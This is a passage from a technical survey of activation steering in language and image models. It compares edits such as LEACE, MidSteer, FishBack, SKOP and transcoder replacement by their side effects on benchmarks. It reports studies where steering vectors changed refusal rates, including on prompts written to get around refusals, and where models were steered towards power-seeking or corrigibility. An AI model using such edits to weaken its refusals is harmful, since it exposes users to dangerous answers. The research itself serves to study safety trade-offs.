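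A common safety check is to measure the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the vectors for behaviours that should stay the same. In these models, even the best of several versions of this measure explained at most 23 per cent of the variance in side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, but side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs.

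### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

Ong and colleagues predict side effects from ordinary, unsteered text. They train a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour at a layer four or five layers after the edit. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the edited layer. Steering with vᵢ should then change the later activation by roughly Wvᵢ, so the forecast for behaviour j is

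(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

A positive number means that steering should strengthen behaviour j, and a negative one that it should weaken it. Because the formula treats the steered behaviour and the measured one differently, it can predict opposite signs. Suppose thoroughness has both its steering vector and its probe along (1, 0), disclosing uncertainty has both along (0, 1), and

W = [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1]

Steering towards thoroughness gives W(1, 0) = (1, 0.5), which raises disclosure by 0.5. Steering towards disclosure gives W(0, 1) = (−0.5, 1), which lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The cosine between the two vectors is zero, which would predict no effect in either direction.

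For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. But plain cosine did nearly as well on its own top tenth, at 66 to 75 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance in all three models. The method has a clearer advantage in ranking side effects, where its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. It also covers behaviours for which no steering vector works.

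The forecast is less useful for finding the largest effects. Knowing how easily each behaviour changes under steering in general helped more, but that requires measurements from other vectors. The forecast can therefore help researchers decide which side effects to test first.

Cosine similarity may be a better predictor for refusals in some models. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors for traits such as openness changed how often models answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones. In five of six models, the cosine between a vector and the model's refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in the vector's effect on prompts written to get around refusals. Ong and colleagues found almost no such relationship in Gemma-3-4B. The two studies used different models and prompts, so a low cosine doesn't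 show that a vector is safe in a new model.

### Why some losses are large and others small

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE on the model's sixth layer, found a feature that was active while the model refused a dangerous request, and clamped it to a high value on every prompt. For comparison, they tested a system prompt about safety and attention steering, which makes some attention heads focus on that system prompt. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a collection of prompts. GSM8K is a set of multi-step maths word problems.

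| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

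Clamp strength made the biggest difference. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 caused most of the damage but only a small part of the effect. Refusals of unsafe requests rose by 5 points, while scores fell by another 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K.

The system prompt seems to do almost no damage to other abilities, but it also led to far fewer refusals of unsafe requests. A weaker clamp that made the model refuse 70 per cent of them might have done little damage too. Attention steering and the clamp at 10 can be compared directly, because they led to nearly the same refusal rate on unsafe requests. They also caused similar losses on MMLU and GSM8K, although one edits attention and the other an SAE feature. This suggests that the loss isn't specific to SAEs.

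Steering with features unrelated to refusal can also cause this damage. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy, some benchmark scores fell even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A refusal feature in Llama-3.1-8B had a similar effect to the one in Phi-3, lowering MMLU from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent and GSM8K from 78.9 to 60.7 per cent.

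*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) also found large losses with Auto Steer, a feature-steering tool from the company Goodfire. Averaged over 14 steering goals, MMLU accuracy fell from 66 to 46 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 87 to 73 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter one. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, so the smaller model lost about half of its accuracy above chance and the larger one about a quarter.

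SteerScope also found less damage in the larger model. A-PSR had a similar effect on the concept in both Gemma models, but relevance fell by 0.48 points in the smaller one and 0.20 in the larger. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because Auto Steer may have steered the two Llama models by different amounts, and layer 20 is at a different relative depth in each Gemma model.

Damage also depends on which tokens are steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares adding the same vector to every token with editing only tokens whose component along the vector falls below a threshold. Both approaches restored honesty and compassion to a similar degree in Llama-3.3-70B. Uniform addition lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, including MMLU, while selective edits mostly preserved them. However, one selective method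 for honesty lowered Llama's scores, though not those of Qwen3.6-27B. In Llama, activations from ordinary prompts lay near or below the honesty threshold, so the method edited many tokens unnecessarily.

Some of the smallest losses in earlier sections came from removing features instead of amplifying them, as when Joseph and colleagues zeroed CLIP's text features. Removal can't move an activation further than the size of the component it removes, while amplification has no such limit. But the removal experiments also used narrower tests, which may partly explain the small losses.

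### What a lower score says about information

Clamping the feature at 12 cut Phi-3's MMLU score almost in half but destroyed very little recoverable information at the edited layer. O'Brien and colleagues added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so the clamp could discard at most one number per token. The drop in score must therefore have come mainly from how later layers used the edited activations.

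One cause may have been a preference for a particular letter. The steered model never refused an MMLU question, but it chose answer C far more often than any other. Suppose it answered C whatever the question on a share q of the questions, and did as well as before on the rest. Its accuracy would be

68.8(1 − q) + 25q

which equals 36.0 when q is 0.75. A model that still knew every answer it had known before could therefore have scored 36 per cent. It would also have chosen C about 81 per cent of the time, so counting its answers would test this explanation. Another test is to average the change in each letter's score over many questions and subtract it. If accuracy recovers, the edit added a constant preference and left the knowledge readable, much as a constant shift can spoil a probe's accuracy without affecting its AUROC.

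A preference for C can't explain the loss on GSM8K, where the model writes out its own solution. But errors compound over several steps, so a modest drop in accuracy per step can more than halve the score. If a problem takes five steps and errors are independent, a final accuracy of 82.5 per cent means getting each step right about 96 per cent of the time. Lowering that to about 81 per cent would bring the final accuracy down to 35.6 per cent.

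Verbosity can have the same effect, because SteerScope allows at most 1,024 tokens for a maths answer and a model steered to elaborate may run out of space before it reaches the result. In one of the experiments above, strong steering towards compassion nearly tripled the length of answers. Rerunning the test with a higher limit would show how much of any drop in score comes from unfinished answers.

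The weak edits that improved MMLU scores are the clearest evidence that a score can change without a matching change in information. Adding a fixed vector can't increase the information an activation contains about the right answer, so these edits must have made existing information easier to use or corrected a bias in the model's answers. Similarly, a score can fall because an edit makes information harder to use or introduces a bias.

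An unchanged MMLU score is also weak evidence that a model's other abilities are intact. Picking one of four answers takes at most two bits of information, so a model could keep its score after losing much of what it would need to explain the answer.

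## Edits designed to disturb less

Researchers usually choose a steering vector for its effect on the concept and measure the damage afterwards. With some newer methods, they first choose which of the model's behaviors to preserve, such as its other predictions or its attention to important tokens. They then look for the edit that changes the concept while disturbing that behavior as little as possible.

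### The smallest change that removes a concept

*LEACE* measures disturbance as the average squared distance that activations move. Let y be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. Of all edits of the form Ah + b, LEACE picks the one that minimises

E‖Ah + b − h‖², subject to Cov(Ah + b, y) = 0

Under the constraint, both groups have the same average activation after the edit. A linear predictor of y that uses the activation then can't achieve a lower squared error than the best one that ignores it.

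Finding the solution takes three steps. Let μ be the overall mean, Σ the covariance of all activations, and δ the difference of means.

1. Moving the overall mean adds distance without helping to meet the constraint, so the edit should keep it fixed. This gives h′ = h − M(h − μ) for some matrix M.
2. The edit has to remove the whole difference between the groups, so Mδ = δ.
3. A row m of M adds mᵀΣm to the average squared change. For a given value of m·δ, this is smallest when m is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ.

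Together they give

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ

The direction w is the best linear probe direction given earlier. Using the covariance of all activations instead of the covariance within each group changes only the length of w. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the probe and removes it along the difference of means. If the mean is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, w equals δ and the formula becomes ordinary directional ablation.

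In the earlier example with tone and length, δ is (2, 0), w points along (1, −0.8), and a long casual sentence has the activation (0.6, 2). Ablation sets its tone to 0. LEACE subtracts the probe's reading of −1 from the tone, raising it to 1.6, the average for sentences of that length. Both edits give the two groups the same mean, but the average squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for ablation.

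LEACE still discards one number per activation, w·h, and guards only against linear readers.

### Switching one concept for another

MidSteer, by Gaintseva and colleagues, extends this approach from removing a concept to replacing it. Their first method, LEACE-Switch, reverses the covariance with y instead of setting it to zero. Its formula is the same as LEACE's but subtracts twice as much, and it becomes plain reflection under the same conditions that turn LEACE into ablation.

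LEACE-Switch moves the long casual sentence to (2.6, 2), the average for formal sentences of that length. Plain reflection would move it to (−0.6, 2), making it even more casual.

But LEACE-Switch works in both directions. If it turns horses into motorcycles, it also turns motorcycles into horses. It also assumes that every input belongs to one concept or the other, which is false for a picture of a cow. MidSteer drops both restrictions. Let a be the covariance of activations with the label for the source concept, and c their covariance with the label for the target. MidSteer finds the smallest change that turns a into c:

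h′ = h + [w·(h − μ) / (w·a)] (c − a), where w = Σ⁻¹a

This edit measures how much of the source an activation contains and replaces that amount with the target. If w·c is zero, a typical motorcycle activation stays where it is. If the two concepts are also equally common, a typical horse activation moves to the same place, so the edited activation no longer shows which concept the prompt requested. LEACE-Switch and reflection both keep this information.

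Gaintseva and colleagues tested changing horses to motorcycles in SDXL. Their baseline was reflection, as in CASteer. They calculated FID between the edited and unedited images.

| Edit | Motorcycle CLIP score, horse prompts | Motorcycle CLIP score, motorcycle prompts | Motorcycle FID | Cow FID | Dog FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – | – |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 | 28.6 |
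| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 | 20.8 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 | 20.7 |

All three edits turned horses into motorcycles about equally well, but only MidSteer left existing motorcycles alone. Cows and dogs changed almost as little with LEACE-Switch as with MidSteer, so the improvement there comes mainly from correcting for the covariance. That correction didn't help every unrelated concept, since pictures of a legislator changed more with MidSteer (FID 27.2) than with reflection (FID 24.6).

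The results for abstract concepts are mixed. When Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B, a classifier's toxicity score fell from 0.371 to 0.281 at the highest strength, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. Reflection at the same strength didn't lower toxicity, and it cut the average rating for unrelated concepts from 8.5 to 3.1 out of 10. In Qwen2.5-14B, MidSteer barely lowered toxicity at the highest strength, from 0.265 to 0.256, and slightly raised it at weaker settings.

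They also switched violence to peace in two image generators. At strengths where MidSteer and reflection produced similar peace scores, MidSteer changed pictures of anger less in SDXL (an FID of 118 versus 141) but more in SANA (138 versus 83).

MidSteer needs an estimate of Σ, which took under 30 minutes to compute for Qwen2.5-14B with 50,000 general prompts. In Llama-2-7B, about 5,000 prompts worked almost as well. Since the edit is a fixed matrix and a constant, users can build it into the model's weights so that it doesn't slow generation.

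### Separating a concept from the rest of the activation

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* aims to hide a concept from nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. The method trains an encoder that turns an activation X into a code Z, and a decoder that rebuilds X from Z and the concept's value C. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between Z and C. Because the decoder receives C separately, Z only needs to hold the other information in X.

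The supporting theorem assumes that X is a function of C and some other content U, that different pairs of U and C always give different activations, and that U is independent of C. If the decoder also reconstructs X perfectly and Z is independent of C, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

The proof is short. Z is computed from X alone and shares no information with C, so

I(X; Z) = I(X; Z | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

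Perfect reconstruction makes the last term, H(X | Z, C), zero. Once C is known, X and U determine each other, so H(X | C) equals H(U | C), which is H(U) because U and C are independent. No other code that hides C can keep more information, since H(X | Z, C) can't be negative.

For example, suppose a prompt makes one of eight equally likely requests and is equally likely to be formal or casual, whatever the request. The activation then carries four bits about the prompt. An ideal code drops the one bit for formality and keeps the three bits for the request.

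If every apology is formal and every invitation casual, no code can hide the formality and still distinguish the two. The simulation mentioned earlier covers milder versions of this conflict. Its content was three numbers, and the concept depended on the first. As that dependence grew, a nonlinear probe for the concept stayed at chance, and the other two numbers remained almost perfectly readable. The first number became harder to read, so the method removed content that would have revealed the concept. Real data contain the same conflict. In the prompts used for steering, topic alone predicted toxicity correctly 71.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

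On short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model, the method reduced a probe's accuracy for gender to about 56 per cent, close to chance. Accuracy for profession stayed at about 74 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the best earlier method, which used profession labels in training. The results for each method are from the best of five training runs.

To steer, they decode Z with a different value of C. Replacing the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B in this way raised the perplexity of its text from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. They therefore added only the difference between two decoded activations:

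h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

Here e is the encoder, d the decoder, and c and c′ the old and new values of the concept. The edit resembles adding back an SAE's reconstruction error. At strength β = 1, this nonlinear method reduced toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. MiMiC, a linear method that matches the means and covariances of the two groups, did only slightly worse, with a toxicity of 0.078 and a perplexity of 3.94, and stayed equally close to the topic.

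The researchers also tested how much information about toxicity survived. New nonlinear probes detected toxicity with 86.8 per cent accuracy from the original activations and 77.1 per cent from the fully replaced ones. Accuracy was 71.3 per cent after MiMiC, but rose to 84.9 per cent when the researchers inverted MiMiC's formula before training the probe. Undoing an invertible edit before probing is therefore a good way to test how much information can be recovered. The version that produces usable text adds to the original activation instead of replacing it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this version erases any information.

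### Protecting the model's other predictions

Two edits of equal length can affect the output by very different amounts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure an edit by how much it changes the probabilities of the next token. For a small edit Δ, this change is approximately

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀGΔ, where G = JᵀHJ

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. J is the matrix of derivatives of the last-layer activation with respect to the edited activation. H is the covariance of the vectors the model uses to score tokens, with each vector weighted by its token's current probability.

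Let q be the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest at the edited layer. The edit that raises the score by ρ with the smallest change in the output is

Δ = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose q is (1, 1), ρ is 1, and the output is four times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, so G has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The step along q is (0.5, 0.5) and has a KL of 0.625. The best step is (0.2, 0.8), which has the same effect on the concept but a KL of 0.4.

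Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They steered until the new form reached a set share of the probability, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens had changed relative to one another. Steering with the difference of means typically changed these relative probabilities 1.4 times as much as FishBack in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times in Qwen3-8B. To isolate the effect of G, they repeated their method with steps along q, which changed them 1.3 to 2.5 times as much.

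These figures are medians, and FishBack beat the difference of means in only about 70 per cent of cases. Each comparison includes only cases where both methods reached the target. At the deepest layer tested in each of the two larger models, G gave no significant improvement. The method also needs a few hundred partial runs of the model for each edit.

Measuring an edit's effect only on the next token may miss side effects. FishBack favors directions that hardly affect the current prediction, but changes along them may still affect later predictions through attention. Tests on longer text would show whether they do.

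### Keeping attention on important tokens

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study edits to the queries inside attention heads. Adding λr to a query changes the score of token j relative to token i in proportion to

λr·(kⱼ − kᵢ)

where k is a token's key. The edit works only by redirecting attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically receive 80 per cent of a head's attention, and steering often moves attention from these focus tokens to the rest.

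Luo and colleagues tried to prevent all such movement by removing the parts of r that overlapped with the main differences between keys, but steering then mostly stopped working. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of r that most change the scores of focus tokens relative to other tokens, so attention can still move from one focus token to another. They apply SKOP to the 20% of heads in which r would disturb the focus tokens most, and leave r unchanged in the others.

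The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns measure the effect of steering towards power-seeking and truthfulness. The other columns give scores for science questions, common sense, maths and instruction following, each averaged over all the steering tasks.

| | Power-seeking (1–4) | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 26.2 |
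| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 | 11.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 25.0 |

SKOP kept almost all of the steering effect and prevented most of the damage, although maths accuracy still fell by nearly nine points. With plain query steering, the model claimed that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza, even though the price was in the prompt. The model could no longer use the price, although steering hadn't destroyed it. With SKOP, the model solved the problem and still added power-seeking remarks.

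The difference also appeared with long prompts. Luo and colleagues hid facts in texts of 16,000 tokens and steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks. The model retrieved 97.8 per cent of the facts without steering, 72.6 per cent with query steering and 88.2 per cent with SKOP.

SKOP needs a set of ordinary tasks to identify the focus tokens, though 250 examples were enough to recover much of the lost accuracy. It may help less with vectors added to the residual stream, since Cheng and colleagues found that little of those vectors' steering effect comes through attention weights. But changes in attention may still account for a larger share of the damage than of the steering effect.

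### Protecting a chosen behaviour

One can also retrain the part of the model that receives the edit. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace one MLP with a transcoder, a network that predicts the MLP's output from its input by way of many sparse features. They train the transcoder and a temporary steering vector together, with three aims:

- With steering on, the model should show the target behaviour.
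- With steering on, it should respond to harmful requests as the original model does.
- With steering off, all its outputs should match the original's.

They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and compute a new one with an ordinary method such as difference of means. They use the new vector to edit 256 of the transcoder's features.

The target was corrigibility. The table gives the average probability of the corrigible answer to two-option questions and the share of harmful requests the model answered. The harmful requests came from three collections not used in training.

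| | Gemma-3-4B: corrigible | Gemma-3-4B: harmful | Llama-3.1-8B: corrigible | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Gemma-3-12B: corrigible | Gemma-3-12B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no steering | 77.1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 17.2% | 73.2% | 10.9% |
| Transcoder, no steering | 78.5% | 10.9% | 79.3% | 16.3% | 78.2% | 11.1% |
| Original, difference of means | 80.3% | 45.9% | 83.2% | 25.8% | 81.5% | 32.8% |
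| Transcoder, difference of means | 79.5% | 14.5% | 82.2% | 14.4% | 84.1% | 12.3% |

The transcoder prevented nearly all of the increase in harmful answers. But it also made the models more corrigible before any steering, so it didn't fully preserve their behaviour. With the transcoder, the steering vector added only 1.0 to 5.9 points of corrigibility, compared with 3.2 to 8.3 in the original models. A weaker vector in the original models might also have done less damage.

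Weaker steering can't explain one of the results for Llama. A vector trained directly on the target answers lowered the original model's corrigibility from 76.7 to 74.1 per cent, but with the transcoder, corrigibility rose to 84.7 per cent. Harmful answers were also less common with the transcoder, at 15.4 per cent compared with 20.4 without it. The transcoder gave no clear safety gain in Llama for OPIUM, which already protects safety when it computes the vector.

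Yu and colleagues trained the transcoder to protect one behaviour, so others could still suffer, including the model's willingness to answer harmless requests.

### Staying near natural activations

A straight path between two natural activations can pass through a region that the model never uses. Suppose the days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, while the midpoint of the shorter arc is on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

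Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fit such curves to activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points along the curve.

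Steering along the curve moved the most probable answer through the days in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. To measure how natural the answers were, the researchers added up the distance between the steered probabilities and the model's unsteered ones. For days of the week, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and the total was 2.8 times lower along the curve on average.

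Wurgaft and colleagues moved a small video model's activation along a curve representing a car's position, and the car moved smoothly up a hill. When they moved the activation along a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

Both paths start and end at the same points, so the curve helps only with intermediate values. Someone who wants the model to answer "Thursday" can use the endpoint directly. The method also needs labelled examples across the whole range of values.

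Its main drawback is that replacing the activation with a point on the curve discards everything else this token's activation held about the prompt, as replacing it with a mean does. Adding only the difference between two points on the curve would keep more of the original activation, but it might also move the result further from the natural region.

### Choosing an edit

Each method's designers ran the comparisons above, using different tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. Prompting is worth trying first because it did well in SteerScope. If prompting isn't enough, the choice of method depends on what the edit must preserve and what data are available.

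| What must survive | Data needed | Edit to try | Test that would reveal failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact original activation | Examples with and without the concept | Add a fixed vector | Subtract the vector and compare with the unsteered activation |
| As much of the activation as possible while removing a concept | Concept labels and several thousand general prompts | LEACE | Train new linear and nonlinear probes for the concept on fresh prompts |
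| Existing examples of the target in a one-way switch | Examples of both concepts and general prompts | MidSteer | Prompt for the target itself and for close relatives of the source |
| Content unrelated to a concept that nonlinear readers must not find | Many labelled activations, with the concept largely independent of the content | Conditional autoencoder | Decode without changing the concept, then train nonlinear probes on the code |
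| The probabilities of unrelated next tokens | Word pairs that differ only in the concept, and access to gradients | FishBack | Compare long answers at equal strength of the concept |
| Access to details in the prompt | A few hundred ordinary tasks | Query steering with SKOP | Ask for facts hidden in long prompts |
| One behaviour known in advance | Examples of that behaviour and the means to retrain a layer | Supervised transcoder replacement | Test other behaviours, with steering on and off |
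| Sensible intermediate values of an ordered concept | Labelled examples across the range | Manifold steering | Ask about other facts in the same prompt |
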